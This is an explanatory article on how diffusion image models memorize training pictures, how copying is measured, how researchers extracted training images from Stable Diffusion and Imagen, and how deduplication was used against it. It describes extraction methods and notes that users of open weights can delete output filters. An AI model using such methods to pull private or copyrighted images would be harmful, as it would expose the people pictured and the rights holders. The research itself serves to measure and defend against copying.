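# Defences against copied training images in diffusion models, and why most fail once the weights are public

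## How diffusion models reproduce training images and how copying is measured

A diffusion model is a neural network that generates images by gradually removing noise from random static. Examples include OpenAI's DALL·E and Stable Diffusion, which anyone can download. Companies train these models on very large collections of captioned images. Stable Diffusion was trained on LAION, a set of billions of image links and captions gathered from the web. Nearly all the images these models generate are new, but occasionally a model reproduces a training image, or a large part of one, almost exactly. Researchers call this memorization. It raises copyright questions when the image belongs to an artist and privacy questions when it shows a private person. *Understanding and Mitigating Copying in Diffusion Models* (Somepalli, Singla et al., 2023) noted that lawsuits were already under way over the liability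 of companies that run image generators.

### Training and sampling

Training starts from a picture x and its caption. The training program draws random noise ε, picks a step t between 1 and some large number, and mixes the two:

xₜ = √aₜ · x + √(1 − aₜ) · ε

The developers fix the numbers aₜ in advance. They fall from 1, where the picture is clean, towards 0, where almost nothing but noise remains. The network N receives the noisy picture, the step number and a numerical form y of the caption, and has to guess the noise. The loss is its squared error:

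L = ‖ε − N(xₜ, t, y)‖²

Training adjusts the weights until this error is small on average over all pictures, steps and draws of noise. Stable Diffusion works the same way, but on a compressed version of each picture, and a second network turns the final result back into pixels.

To make a new image, the program starts from pure noise, which a number called the seed determines. The network guesses the noise, and subtracting the guess gives an estimate of the finished picture:

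x̂ = (xₜ − √(1 − aₜ) · N(xₜ, t, y)) / √aₜ

A common sampler then mixes this estimate with the guessed noise again, at a slightly lower noise level, and repeats the process, often 50 times. Early estimates are blurred, and later ones fill in the details. A different seed gives different starting noise and normally a different picture.

A text encoder turns the prompt into a text embedding, a list of numerical vectors, before it reaches the image network. Stable Diffusion 1.4, the 2022 version on which most of the research is based, uses the encoder from CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions. Its embedding always has 77 vectors, one for each word or word fragment. The software cuts off longer prompts and fills up shorter ones by repeating the marker that ends the text (Kim and No, *Memorization In Stable Diffusion Is Unexpectedly Driven by CLIP Embeddings*, 2026).

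The embedding influences the image through layers called cross-attention. Wei, Yuan and colleagues (2025) give the standard formula in their survey *Responsible Diffusion*:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(Q·Kᵀ / √d) · V

Q comes from the partly denoised image, K and V come from the text embedding, and d is the dimension of the vectors. The product Q·Kᵀ scores how well each region of the image matches each text vector, and the softmax turns these scores into weights that add up to one. Each region then receives a weighted average of the text vectors, with the best matches weighted most heavily.

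One more ingredient strengthens the prompt. During training the program leaves out some captions, so that the network also learns to guess the noise with no prompt at all, written ∅. When generating, it makes both guesses and exaggerates the difference between them. This is classifier-free guidance:

guided guess = N(xₜ, t, ∅) + g · [N(xₜ, t, y) − N(xₜ, t, ∅)]

With g = 1, the formula gives the ordinary guess with the prompt. Users usually choose a higher value, and 7.5 is typical.

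### Why every seed leads to the same picture

When a prompt is memorized, the model generates nearly the same image whatever the seed. *How Diffusion Models Memorize* (Kim, Kim and Lee, 2025) traces the cause from the first denoising step to the last.

At the first step the input is pure noise and holds no trace of any picture, so the estimate with the prompt depends almost entirely on the prompt. An ordinary prompt fits many pictures, and the guess with the smallest expected error is a kind of average of them. Suppose instead that the network has reached a very low loss on one training picture x* and its caption. Then its first estimate is already close to x*. Writing a for the value of aₜ at this step, the probability that the estimate lies within a distance r of x* is at least

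1 − ((1 − a)/a) · (loss / r²)

apart from a correction that vanishes as a approaches zero. Because a is tiny, the factor (1 − a)/a is large, and the bound promises something only when the loss on that pair is extremely small. That condition is a demanding one, which fits the rarity of memorized prompts.

Without a prompt, the model has no information about which image to produce, so its estimate lands near μ, the average of all training images. Guidance combines this with the prompted estimate to give roughly μ + g · (x* − μ), where x* is the training image. At g = 7.5, the result lies in the same direction from the average as x*, but 7.5 times as far away. This overshoot carries into the next noisy image, which both estimates use as input, so even the unprompted estimate now starts from an image that leans towards x*. At the last step, the final error equals the error of the prompted estimate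 plus (g − 1) times the remaining difference between the two estimates. The model produces a clean copy when both estimates have reached x*.

Kim and colleagues tested this on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with 446 prompts, each paired with its training image, and generated 20 images per prompt. For 135 prompts, at least one image was a copy. The first prompted estimate was closer to the training image for these prompts than for the other 311. Over the next few steps, the median distance fell sharply for the 135 prompts and grew for the others. Stable Diffusion 2.1 and another public model, Realistic Vision, behaved in much the same way. The argument depends in large part on these measurements, because several of the proofs assume that the network always makes the best possible prediction, which no real network does.

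### What makes a model memorize

*On Memorization in Diffusion Models* (Gu, Du and colleagues, 2023) shows that if a diffusion model exactly minimizes its training loss on a finite set of images, it can only reproduce those images. *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization* (Marion and Wu, 2026) stresses that this separates diffusion models from image classifiers, which can fit their training data perfectly and still do well on new data.

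Ordinary models avoid this mainly because their training stops long before that point. In *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize* (2025), Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues trained networks on sets of 128 to 32,768 small grey portraits. Image quality levelled off after about 100,000 training steps, whatever the size of the set. Copying began later, at roughly 300 steps per training picture, so a set ten times larger allows about ten times as much training before copying starts. Networks with more channels in each layer started to copy sooner, but they also reached good quality sooner.

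A network's size can greatly affect how much it memorizes. *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples* (2026) reports that a network of width 4,096 had memorized more than 95% of its data after 4,000 passes through it, while one of width 256 had barely reached 10% after 100,000. Gu and colleagues found that making a network two and a half times as wide raised the largest set of pictures it could copy almost completely from about 1,000 to about 5,000. Extra depth had no such consistent effect.

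These experiments use small sets in which each picture normally appears once. Web collections contain duplicates, which is one reason a model trained on billions of pictures copies mainly a few of them. Somepalli and colleagues searched a subset of 8 million LAION images and found around 50 groups of near-identical pictures with at least 250 members each, some 45,000 images altogether. Stable Diffusion 1.4 reproduced pictures from some of these groups, but only where the captions within the group were also similar.

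That detail led them to test the captions separately, by fine-tuning Stable Diffusion 2.1 on smaller datasets. When they repeated pictures with the same captions, copying increased with the number of repeats. When they gave each repeat a different caption, copying decreased. How specific the captions were also mattered. Using one caption for every picture gave the least copying, machine-written descriptions of each picture gave the most, and unique strings of random words fell in between. They think a specific caption works like a key that retrieves one picture, and that it works best when it relates to the picture.

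Gu and colleagues got a more extreme result by training a model from scratch on the 50,000 small photographs in CIFAR-10. Without labels, the model produced no copies. When each picture had its own arbitrary label, unrelated to its content, more than 65% of the generated images were copies. So labels that describe the pictures make copying more likely, but unique labels can be enough, at least in a model that sees each picture thousands of times.

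Kim and No identify another cause in the text encoder. Every memorized prompt reported in earlier work was shorter than 40 tokens. The remaining places in the embedding, more than 30, hold near-identical copies of the end marker, whose vector summarizes the entire prompt. The model still produced something close to its original output when they blanked out the vectors of the prompt's own words, but the image broke down when they kept only those vectors. They note that Stable Diffusion 2.1 fills the empty places differently and makes far fewer exact copies. But its developers had also removed duplicates from its training data, and Somepalli and colleagues credit this for the improvement in their own tests. Because the two changes came together, comparing the versions cannot separate their effects.

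### What counts as a copy

In verbatim memorization, the model reproduces a whole training image nearly pixel for pixel, whatever the seed. In template memorization, it reproduces only part of the image, such as the layout or background, while other details vary. *The Null Is the Hard Part* (2026), which develops exact statistical tests for memorization, gives an example of template memorization from Stable Diffusion 2, where 65 training images show the same room with different flooring. When prompted, the model reproduces the room but varies the floor.

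Most studies draw on a list of 500 prompts that Ryan Webster published in 2023 for the first version of Stable Diffusion. The list distinguishes copies of the caption's own picture from copies of other training pictures, but both are verbatim in the sense used here. Kim and colleagues count 116 verbatim cases, 229 template cases, and 155 for which the original evaluation found no copy. The list for Stable Diffusion 2 has 4 verbatim cases and 215 template cases. Cleaner data probably explains part of the drop in verbatim cases. Template cases can remain after cleaning because a search for duplicates can miss two photographs of a room with different floors.

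Memorizing a picture is also different from learning a concept or a style. A model that has memorized one photograph of a car can reproduce that photograph, while a model that has learned what cars look like can draw cars nobody has ever photographed. Similarly, a model that can imitate a painter's style may not be able to reproduce any of the paintings. Kowalczuk, Hintersdorf and colleagues stress this distinction in *Finding Dori* (2026) because the remedies differ. Concept-unlearning methods stop a model from drawing cars altogether, which goes too far for someone who wants only one photograph removed. Template memorization is a borderline case, because a layout shared by 65 pictures is somewhat like a general concept. *Mitigating Memorization in Text-to-Image Diffusion via Region-Aware Prompt Augmentation* (2026) accordingly treats copying as a matter of degree.

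### Scores and thresholds

The simplest measure is pixel distance, the square root of the summed squared differences between two images' pixels. A fixed threshold works badly because plain images are close to many others. Gu et al. and Bonnaire et al. therefore count a generated image as a copy if its distance to the nearest training image is less than a third of its distance to the second nearest. This rule suits small, clean datasets, but in a web dataset it would miss the most likely copies, those of duplicated images, because the two nearest training images would be almost equally distant. Pixel distance also changes a lot with a slight shift or crop that a viewer would hardly notice.

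Work on Stable Diffusion mostly uses the SSCD score instead. SSCD is a network that Ed Pizzi and colleagues trained in 2022 to detect copied images. It turns each image into a vector, and the score is the cosine of the angle between two images' vectors, which is 1 for identical images and near 0 for unrelated ones. An image usually counts as a copy if it scores above 0.7, a threshold that *Detecting, Explaining, and Mitigating Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2024) used and later papers adopted.

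The SSCD score above which an image counts as a copy is a convention, and it varies between papers. Marion and Wu use 0.6. Somepalli and colleagues use 0.5, which also catches partial copies. They generated images from 100,000 prompts that users had written for Stable Diffusion 2.1 and compared them with about 400 million training images. About 1.2% of the generated images scored above 0.5. The researchers think the true rate is higher, because a search by SSCD score is unlikely to find every match, but some of their hits were false alarms caused by plain textures.

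Each score describes one generated image, so judging a model takes many scores. Kowalczuk and colleagues define the memorization rate as the share of tested training images for which at least one of ten generations, each from a different seed, scores above 0.7. Suppose that ten images generated from one prompt score 0.41, 0.38, 0.74, 0.52, 0.66, 0.35, 0.44, 0.71, 0.49 and 0.58 against the training image. The average is only 0.53, but the training image counts as memorized because the highest score is 0.74. A training image whose generations never score above 0.55 does not count. If two of five tested images counted as memorized, the rate would be 0.4. For Stable Diffusion 1.4, Kowalczuk and colleagues measured a rate of 0.98 on the verbatim prompts and 0.00 on ordinary training prompts.

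The number of attempts affects the measured rate of copying. An image that a model reproduces in one attempt out of twenty on average has a 40% chance of counting as memorized after ten attempts and a 64% chance after twenty. A rate of zero therefore means only that no copy appeared in the attempts made with those prompts.

The SSCD score often misses template copies, in which the model reproduces only part of a training image. On Stable Diffusion 1.4 without any defence, *Memorization Lives in a Few Attention Heads* (2026) reports a mean score of 0.79 for verbatim prompts and 0.43 for template prompts, far below the usual threshold. *Reconstructing Template-Memorized Images from Natural Prompts* (2025) explains that the score compares whole images, so the part that varies can outweigh the part the model copied. The paper relies on visual inspection instead, which is slow. *Finding NeMo*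 (2024) uses the score to classify the known prompts, calling a prompt verbatim if the highest score among ten generations exceeds 0.7 and template otherwise. Under that definition, a memorization rate with a threshold of 0.7 captures almost no template copies, and a defence can bring the rate to zero without reducing them.

Nearly all of these figures also come from one old model, Stable Diffusion 1.4. Kowalczuk and colleagues chose it because it was the only model with a comprehensive public list of memorized prompts. According to Kim and No, nobody had yet systematically examined newer models such as Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX. Low rates of copying are plausible in those models, given better training data, but nobody has measured them to the same standard.

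### Where a developer can act, and who can undo it

Before training, a developer can remove duplicates or reject pictures that the model shows signs of memorizing. This affects what the weights contain, and doing it late means training the model again. During generation, software can add words to the prompt, alter the text embedding, damp the cross-attention or change the guidance, all without changing the weights. A filter can compare the finished image with known pictures and withhold it if it is too similar to one of them. Developers who discover copies after training can also edit the weights, by setting some of them to zero or by training a little further.

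How well each defence works depends on who runs the model. The user of a hosted model sends a prompt to the operator's servers and receives an image or a refusal. Security researchers call this black-box access. The user can rephrase the prompt and retry many times, and can change the seed or guidance if the operator allows it. The filter runs on the operator's servers, where the user can't tamper with it, and the operator can quickly improve it or close the user's account.

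Anyone who downloads open weights has the parameters and usually the source code, which Wei and colleagues call white-box access. They can delete the few lines of code that run a filter, as well as any code that adjusts prompts or guidance. Kowalczuk and colleagues therefore consider such defences useful for models behind an interface but not a permanent protection for models that people run themselves. Users can also skip the text encoder and feed any embedding to the image network. Because they have the weights and the loss formula is public, they can even search for an embedding that minimises the loss on a chosen picture. This is called an adversarial embedding, and it need not correspond to any sentence a person could type.

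## Extracting training images from Stable Diffusion and Imagen

In *Diffusion Art or Digital Forgery?*, Somepalli, Singla and colleagues (2022) made the first systematic search for copied training images in Stable Diffusion's output. They took 9,000 random captions from a 12-million-image subset of LAION, generated one image from each with version 1.4, and compared every result with all 12 million. About 170 of the generated images, or 1.88%, had a similarity score above 0.5 with a training image, but never with the one whose caption was used as the prompt. Instead, certain phrases seemed to bring up certain training images. Roughly one in five images generated from prompts containing "Canvas Wall Art Print" showed the same sofa.

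They thought the true rate was higher, because they had searched less than 0.6% of the training data. Stable Diffusion also reproduced Edvard Munch's *The Scream*, which was outside the part they searched. But LAION captions contain many phrases of this kind, so other prompts might produce fewer copies. The training pictures in the closest matches appeared in the dataset 34 times on average, compared with about 12 times for a random picture. Duplicated pictures were therefore a good place to start looking for copies.

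### How the extraction worked

The next year, Nasr, Hayes and colleagues did this on a much larger scale in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023). Researchers usually cite the paper as Carlini et al., after Nicholas Carlini, another lead author.

The researchers considered attackers with either black-box or white-box access. Only the white-box attacker can choose the starting noise or make the network denoise a given picture. The researchers assumed that both attackers know the captions of some training pictures, because they wanted to measure the worst case. They used only black-box access to attack Stable Diffusion, although its weights were public.

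A training picture x counts as extracted if the attacker, who has not seen x, produces an image x̂ that is close enough to it. They used the pixel distance, but divided by the number of pixel values d so that it stays between 0 and 1:

distance(x, x̂) = √( Σ (xᵢ − x̂ᵢ)² / d )

They set the limit at 0.15. For comparison, saving a picture as a medium-quality JPEG changes it by about 0.02. A likeness alone does not meet this definition. A prompt for a photograph of Barack Obama gave a recognizable picture of him, but every training picture was more than 0.3 away from it.

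The researchers first looked for near-duplicates among 160 million training images. Comparing every pair pixel by pixel would have taken far too much computation, so they used CLIP to reduce each image from 786,432 pixel values to 512 numbers, and counted two images as near-duplicates if these numbers were very similar. They then used the captions of the 350,000 most duplicated images as prompts.

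The researchers generated 500 images for each caption, each from a different seed, for a total of 175 million. To make this practical, they used a sampler that removes more noise at each step, which ran about ten times faster but produced slightly worse images.

Next they had to identify the copies without consulting the training images. A memorized prompt gives nearly the same image from every seed, so for each caption they looked for a group of at least ten images that all nearly matched one another. If they found one, they predicted that it showed a memorized image. A single matching pair would have been much weaker evidence, because 500 images form 124,750 pairs and some will match by accident.

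Different images with the same plain background are often close in pixel distance, so the researchers split each image into 16 tiles of 128 by 128 pixels, measured the distance between each pair of corresponding tiles, and kept the largest value. Suppose two images show different shoes on the same grey background, with 14 identical tiles and two tiles, containing the shoes, that are 0.3 apart. The distance over the whole image is √(2/16 × 0.3²), or about 0.11, which is low enough to count as a copy. The tiled distance is 0.3, which is high enough to tell the two images apart.

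Finally, they sorted the groups by how similar their members were and compared them with the real training pictures. Ninety-four pictures met the 0.15 limit. They also checked the top 1,000 generated images by eye and found 13 more near-copies that did not meet the limit. They give the total as 109, although 94 and 13 add up to 107.

With a strict cut-off, the method identified 50 memorized images with no false positives. With a cut-off loose enough to catch all the extracted images, more than half of its predictions were correct.

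Most of the extracted pictures had at least 100 near-duplicates in the training data, though 100 copies is only about a millionth of the training set. Photographs with a recognizable person as the main subject made up 58% of the extracted pictures, products for sale 17%, and logos and posters 14%. One of the photographs was a portrait of the American evangelist Ann Graham Lotz, which the model reproduced almost perfectly when the prompt was only her name. About 35% of the pictures came with an explicit notice restricting their use. Another 61% had no notice of their own but may have fallen under the copyright of the website that hosted them.

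### Imagen and pictures without duplicates

"Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models", which Google researchers co-wrote, also reports the experiment on Imagen, a Google model that the public could not download. Imagen had 2 billion parameters, against 890 million for Stable Diffusion. The researchers again generated 500 images per caption, but only for the 1,000 most duplicated captions, and found 23 memorized pictures.

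"Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models" reports a much higher extraction rate for Imagen than for Stable Diffusion, 2.3% compared with about 0.03%. The two rates are hard to compare because the Imagen captions came from the 1,000 most duplicated images, while the Stable Diffusion captions came from the 350,000 most duplicated. Testing Imagen on its own 350,000 most duplicated images would probably have lowered its rate.

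In another experiment, the researchers compared the two models more fairly. They ranked training pictures by how unusual they were, measured by the average distance between a picture's CLIP description and those of its 1,000 nearest neighbours in the training set. From the 500 most unusual pictures in Imagen's data they extracted three, each of which appeared there only once. From the 10,000 most unusual in Stable Diffusion's data they extracted none. They suggest that Imagen memorized more because it was larger and had trained for longer on a smaller dataset, but the experiment cannot separate these causes. Nobody outside Google could check the copies, because Imagen's training data were not public. If a model can memorize a picture that appears only once in its data, as the Imagen result suggests, removing duplicates cannot prevent all copying.

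### What the counts leave open

The experiment showed that someone who could only enter prompts could extract training images from a leading public model. It did not measure how often this happens in ordinary use, because the researchers chose captions for heavily duplicated images, copied the wording from the training data, and tried each caption 500 times.

Stable Diffusion had memorized more pictures than the 109 that were found. The researchers tried only the captions of about 0.2% of the training pictures, plus those of the 10,000 unusual ones. Requiring ten matching images excludes pictures that the model copies only occasionally. If the model reproduces a picture in 1% of attempts, 500 images will contain about five copies on average, and the chance of reaching ten is about 3%. The pixel distance also misses most template copies.

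"Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models" also reports an experiment on 16 smaller models, each trained on half of CIFAR-10. Together they generated about a million images, which included copies of 1,280 training pictures, or 2.5% of the dataset. A white-box test, which had access to the weights and used the training loss, correctly identified 71% of the training pictures while wrongly flagging 1% of other pictures. The weights therefore held traces of many more pictures than the models reproduced. This does not mean the models could have copied 71% of their data, because recognizing a picture is much easier than reproducing it.

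*Reconstructing Template-Memorized Images from Natural Prompts* tests prompts closer to ordinary use. The researchers collected 108 product phrases from shopping websites, such as "unisex t-shirt", without consulting the training data. They added simple descriptions such as "floral" or "blue" and generated 11,400 images with Stable Diffusion 1.4. Forty-three of the phrases produced at least one template copy, and the researchers found 67 different templates in all. The prompt "blue Unisex T-Shirt" produced a real person's face.

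They then searched two collections of real prompts for these phrases and found them in 818 of 1.8 million Stable Diffusion prompts and 12,706 of 7.13 million Midjourney prompts, fewer than one in 500 in both cases. When they ran 35 of the shortest of these prompts through Stable Diffusion 1.4, 15 produced template copies. This shows that ordinary users could run into copies by accident, but 15 of 35 is not an estimate of how often that happens, because the researchers picked the prompts and judged the results by eye.

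### Webster's one-step test

Generating 175 million images is too expensive for most researchers. Webster (2023), in *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models*, found a cheaper way to identify memorized captions. They give a clear picture after a single denoising step, while ordinary captions give a blur. This fits the finding that the model's first estimate for a memorized prompt is already close to the training picture.

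Webster turned this into two tests. The white-box test measures how much a single step changes the starting noise:

score(y) = ‖σε − D(σε, y)‖²

Here σε is random noise at its starting strength, y is the caption, and D gives the denoised result. A high score means the network has turned the noise into a definite picture straight away. The black-box test needs only images, but the attacker must be able to set the number of steps, as Midjourney's users could. The program generates one-step images from four seeds, marks the edges in each, and counts the places where the same edges recur.

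Webster ran the white-box test once on the captions of the 2 million most duplicated images and kept the best 30,000 for the edge test. Webster estimated that the edge test needs about 2,000 times fewer network runs per caption than generating 500 finished images. The white-box screening adds little computation, but it means the search on Stable Diffusion 1 was not a true black-box attack. Webster also generated 500 full images for the best candidates, which made the results much more precise.

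Webster searched LAION for the closest match to find out which picture a model had copied, masking out the part that varied in templates. The table gives the number of copies found in six models. OpenJourney and Realistic Vision are versions of Stable Diffusion 1 that other developers had trained further.

| Model | Duplicates removed before training | Copies of the caption's own picture | Copies of another picture | Template copies |
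|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1 | No | 71 | 37 | 45 |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | Yes | 4 | 0 | 21 |
| DeepFloyd IF | Yes | 2 | 0 | 15 |
| Midjourney v4 | Unknown | 2 | 5 | 8 |
| OpenJourney | No | 73 | 14 | 29 |
| Realistic Vision | No | 90 | 15 | 32 |

The counts for Midjourney and DeepFloyd IF are probably too low, because Webster only tried prompts that had worked on Stable Diffusion 1, and only about 100 of them on Midjourney. Even so, Midjourney, a hosted model whose weights and training data are secret, reproduced some of the same pictures. The two modified versions of Stable Diffusion 1 still copied training images, and Realistic Vision produced more exact copies than the original, so further training for another purpose does not remove memorized pictures.

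### The prompts used to test defences

Most later studies rely on the 500 prompts that were the strongest candidates from this search, though Webster did not design them as a test of defences. *Broken Memories* (2026), for example, uses all 500 for versions 1.4 and 1.5 and a separate list of 219 for version 2.1.

Kim and No warn against treating the whole list as memorized. Some prompts produce copies only with particular seeds, some produce badly damaged images, and some match a training picture other than the intended one. For their main analysis, they kept only the 86 prompts labelled as copying the caption's own picture and added 372 from elsewhere that passed strict checks. The choice of prompts strongly affects the baseline for judging a defence. In *You Don't Need All That Attention* (2026), undefended Stable Diffusion 1.4 has an average SSCD score of 0.88 on a selection of strongly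 memorized verbatim prompts and 0.52 on all 500.

The list also covers few distinct pictures. Hong, Oh and Sung (2024), in *MemBench*, counted 111 for Stable Diffusion 1, treating pictures with the same layout as one. They wanted a larger test set, but LAION was no longer available, so they searched for prompts without it. Their search relies on a warning sign from earlier work. At the first denoising step, the noise predicted with a memorized prompt differs unusually strongly from the noise predicted without a prompt. D denotes the size of this difference.

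The program starts with a sentence of blanks. It picks a position at random, uses the language model BERT to suggest likely words for it, and computes D for each suggestion. Then it draws one with probability proportional to exp(D/K), where a smaller K favours the highest-scoring words more strongly. Over many rounds the sentence tends to become one that triggers copying. For each promising sentence the researchers generated 100 images, kept groups of at least 20 similar ones, looked for the originals with a reverse image search, and checked the matches by hand. This took about two hours on one graphics processor for each memorized picture. They used the same procedure to create variations of known prompts.

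MemBench, the resulting test set, has 3,000 prompts for Stable Diffusion 1 that lead to only 151 different pictures, and 1,500 prompts for Stable Diffusion 2 that lead to 55. With an average of about 20 or more prompts per picture, a defence that happens to work on one picture can improve the result for dozens of prompts.

Hong and colleagues also measure how a defence affects the visual quality of images and how well they fit their prompts, and repeat both measurements with ordinary captions. Without a defence, 45% of the images that Stable Diffusion 1.4 generated from the MemBench prompts scored above 0.5 for similarity to a memorized picture. The researchers' target was the pictures that Google's image search returned for the same prompts, which fitted the prompts better than Stable Diffusion's images and had a similarity score of only 0.09. None of the four defences they tested came close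 to that score without making the images fit their prompts less well.

In 2026, *The Null Is the Hard Part* re-examined MemBench. The researchers could still retrieve only 61 of the original pictures for Stable Diffusion 1.4, and they generated 1,826 images from the prompts for those 61 pictures. Of these images, 39 (2.1%) were pixel-level copies, and they showed only five different pictures. Most of the memorization in MemBench concerns layouts.

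Even without memorization, an image generated from a picture's caption will resemble that picture more than it resembles a random one, because the caption describes the picture. When they used random pictures as the baseline, they wrongly flagged 596 of 2,365 pictures that the model had not memorized. They therefore generated images from the captions of 300 non-memorized pictures and accepted a MemBench picture only if its typical SSCD score was clearly higher than theirs. Thirty-six of the 61 passed. When they used the highest score among several images instead of the typical one, about 46 passed, because the model copies some pictures only occasionally.

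### Later models

All these experiments tested models from 2022 and 2023, and the newer models tested so far copy less. *You Don't Need All That Attention* ran Webster's 500 prompts through Stable Diffusion 3, and only 39 scored above 0.3. Those 39 averaged 0.34, well below any usual threshold for a copy. *Memorization Lives in a Few Attention Heads* reports 32 such prompts. Cleaner data is a likely reason. *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (2024), which introduced Stable Diffusion 3, reports that removing near-duplicates cut the number of suspected copies to a fifth in a test that also looked for groups of ten matching images.

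But Webster found the 500 prompts by searching the first version, so low scores show only that Stable Diffusion 3 does not copy those pictures. It may have memorized others. In *Reconstructing Template-Memorized Images from Natural Prompts*, product phrases that had worked on Stable Diffusion 1.4 also produced recognizable templates in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, FLUX Schnell and Midjourney v6.1, though to a lesser extent and often in altered form.

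Researchers still have few verified pairs of prompts and copied pictures for SDXL, a larger version of Stable Diffusion. To test its defence on SDXL, *Steering Away from Memorization* (2026) therefore fine-tuned the model on 51 of Webster's pairs to make it copy the pictures.

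## Removing data before training: DALL·E 2 and Stable Diffusion

Stable Diffusion 1 mainly copied images that appeared many times in its training data. The obvious remedy is to remove the duplicates before training, and OpenAI had already tried this on DALL·E 2, the image generator it introduced in 2022. OpenAI described its method in detail that year, and the developers of Stable Diffusion 3 later borrowed parts of it.

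### How OpenAI removed duplicates

OpenAI's internal predecessors to DALL·E 2 sometimes reproduced training images exactly. To measure how often, the researchers generated images from 50,000 training captions, ranked the results by similarity to the caption's original image, and checked the closest matches by hand. They found a few hundred true copies, a rate of less than 1%, but still wanted to reduce it to zero.

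Almost all the copied pictures were simple vector graphics, which contain little information and are probably easy to memorize. They also all had near-duplicates in the data, though these were not always identical. For example, the data might contain drawings of the same clock at one o'clock, two o'clock, and so on.

OpenAI planned to use a neural network to find groups of similar pictures and keep only one from each group, but the number of comparisons made this difficult. A set of n pictures contains about n²/2 pairs, so 200 million pictures give about 20 quadrillion. DALL·E 2's dataset held hundreds of millions of pictures, and OpenAI estimated that it would need hundreds of quadrillions of comparisons.

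The researchers therefore sorted the pictures into 1,024 clusters of similar pictures and looked for duplicates only within each cluster. If 200 million pictures were divided equally, each cluster would hold about 195,000 pictures, which form about 19 billion pairs. All the clusters together would contain about 2 × 10¹³ pairs, roughly a thousandth of the original number. Real clusters differ in size, so the saving is somewhat smaller.

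This shortcut misses near-duplicates that fall into different clusters, because the program never compares them. On a small part of the data, the search found 85% of all duplicate pairs. OpenAI then clustered the data five times, fitting the clusters to a different random sample each time so that the boundaries moved. A pair separated in one clustering could end up together in another. This raised the share found to 97%, but took about five times the work.

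Each search missed 15% of the pairs, so if the five had been independent, all of them would have missed the same pair less than once in 10,000 (0.15⁵). Together they actually missed 3%, which is worse than two independent searches would have done (0.15², or 2.25%). This is probably because some pairs are harder to find than others. Two pictures that differ more lie further apart, so almost any set of boundaries is more likely to separate them.

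The 3% of duplicate pairs that the search misses matter less for pictures with many copies than for those with few. A group of 100 copies contains 4,950 pairs, and a search that misses 3% of them still matches every copy with many others, so the filter removes nearly all of the copies. The duplicates that survive probably come mostly from small groups.

Deduplication removed almost a quarter of the dataset, which surprised OpenAI. Many of the removed pictures were useful. The pictures of clocks, for example, could help a model learn to tell the time. To check for damage, the researchers trained two models with the same settings, one on the full data and one on the reduced data. Human judges slightly preferred the model trained on the reduced data, and OpenAI concluded that the repeats had been hurting quality.

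Removing data can still change what a model learns in unintended ways. OpenAI saw this with its filters for violent and sexual pictures, which were separate from deduplication and removed about 5% of the data. The filters cut the frequency of the word "woman" in the captions by 14%, but that of "man" by only 6%. OpenAI corrected most of the imbalance by giving some of the remaining pictures more weight in training. It reported this comparison of word frequencies for the content filters but not for deduplication, which removed about five times as much data.

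### How much the retest proves

OpenAI then repeated the search for copies with the new model. No generated image matched the training image whose caption served as its prompt. The researchers also compared each of the 50,000 generated images with the entire training set, in case the model had copied some other image, and again found no matches.

Going from a few hundred copies to none is a large improvement, but the test could easily have missed rare copies. If one caption in 100,000 still produced a copy, a test of 50,000 captions would find none 61% of the time, yet a dataset of 200 million pictures would contain 2,000 such captions. OpenAI also generated only one image per caption in the retest, whereas Nasr and colleagues tried each caption 500 times and concentrated on the most duplicated pictures. Nasr and colleagues could not run their attack on DALL·E 2's training data because OpenAI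 has never published it. OpenAI described deduplication as a first step that does not fully explain why models memorize.

### Copies that survive deduplication

Nasr and colleagues tested removing duplicates on CIFAR-10, the set of 50,000 small photographs from which their models had copied 1,280 pictures. They used a standard duplicate finder to remove every picture that was more than 85% similar to one they kept, which took out 5,275 pictures, about a tenth of the set. They then trained a model on the rest, again generated about a million images, and found copies of 986 training pictures, a drop of 23%.

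The comparison is rough, because the 1,280 copies came from 16 models that each trained on half the dataset. Still, the result shows that a model can copy hundreds of pictures that have no close duplicates. The models trained on each CIFAR-10 picture many times, and that repetition alone can be enough to cause copying. Nasr and colleagues expected deduplication to work much better on web collections, where they had seen a stronger link between repetition and copying. Even there, deduplication cannot prevent all copying, because Imagen copied pictures that were unique in its training data.

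Another experiment in the same paper tested how few copies of a picture leave a detectable trace in a model. The researchers made pictures of random noise, added some of them to the training data different numbers of times, and then scored how clearly the model's loss separated them from similar noise pictures it had never seen. Some reached the highest possible score after two insertions. Random noise is an extreme case, but the result suggests that cutting a hundred copies to two may not be enough to hide that a picture was in the data.

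Webster found template copies, which match a training image except in a part that varies, in Stable Diffusion 2 and DeepFloyd IF, even though the developers of both had removed duplicates. A duplicate finder keeps photographs of one room that differ only in the floor, so the model still trains on the rest of the room many times. Webster compared pictures with and without a mask over the part that varied. The template pictures probably had very many duplicates with the mask, but relatively few without it.

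A looser search could remove such families. Webster suggests grouping pictures by what they show, and cites earlier work that discarded about half of a 400-million-image LAION set in this way without harming a CLIP model trained on the rest. It is less clear whether an image generator could lose that much data without harm. A search loose enough to catch 65 photographs of one room would also discard many pictures that are only similar, such as different photographs of the same famous building.

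### Stable Diffusion 2 and 3

Stability AI used different methods to find duplicate images for Stable Diffusion 2 and 3. For version 2, according to Webster, it used a perceptual hash. A program shrinks each picture, works out which coarse patterns of light and dark are strong in it, and records the result as a short string of bits. Two pictures count as duplicates if their strings differ in only a few places.

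This catches copies that differ in file size or compression, but not much else. *MONET* (2026), which describes an open dataset of captioned pictures, found that flipping a picture, cropping it or shifting its colours can change the string as much as swapping in an unrelated picture, so no threshold can separate duplicates from the rest. The SSCD score stayed high under these changes.

The version 3 developers therefore switched to SSCD, according to *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis*. They converted every image into an SSCD vector and sorted the vectors into 16,000 clusters, a number they chose with OpenAI's work in mind. This is sixteen times as many clusters as OpenAI used, so each search is shorter, but more duplicate pairs end up in different clusters.

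Within a cluster, the program goes through the pictures in order, skipping any it has already marked for removal. For each unmarked picture, it marks every other picture whose similarity to it exceeds a threshold.

When pictures change gradually, this rule shrinks large families of near-duplicates but can keep more than one member. Suppose the threshold is 0.7 and three pictures show a clock at one, two and three o'clock. The first and second score 0.8 against each other, as do the second and third, but the first and third score 0.6. The program keeps the first and marks the second. It then skips the second and keeps the third, which is not similar enough to the first to be marked.

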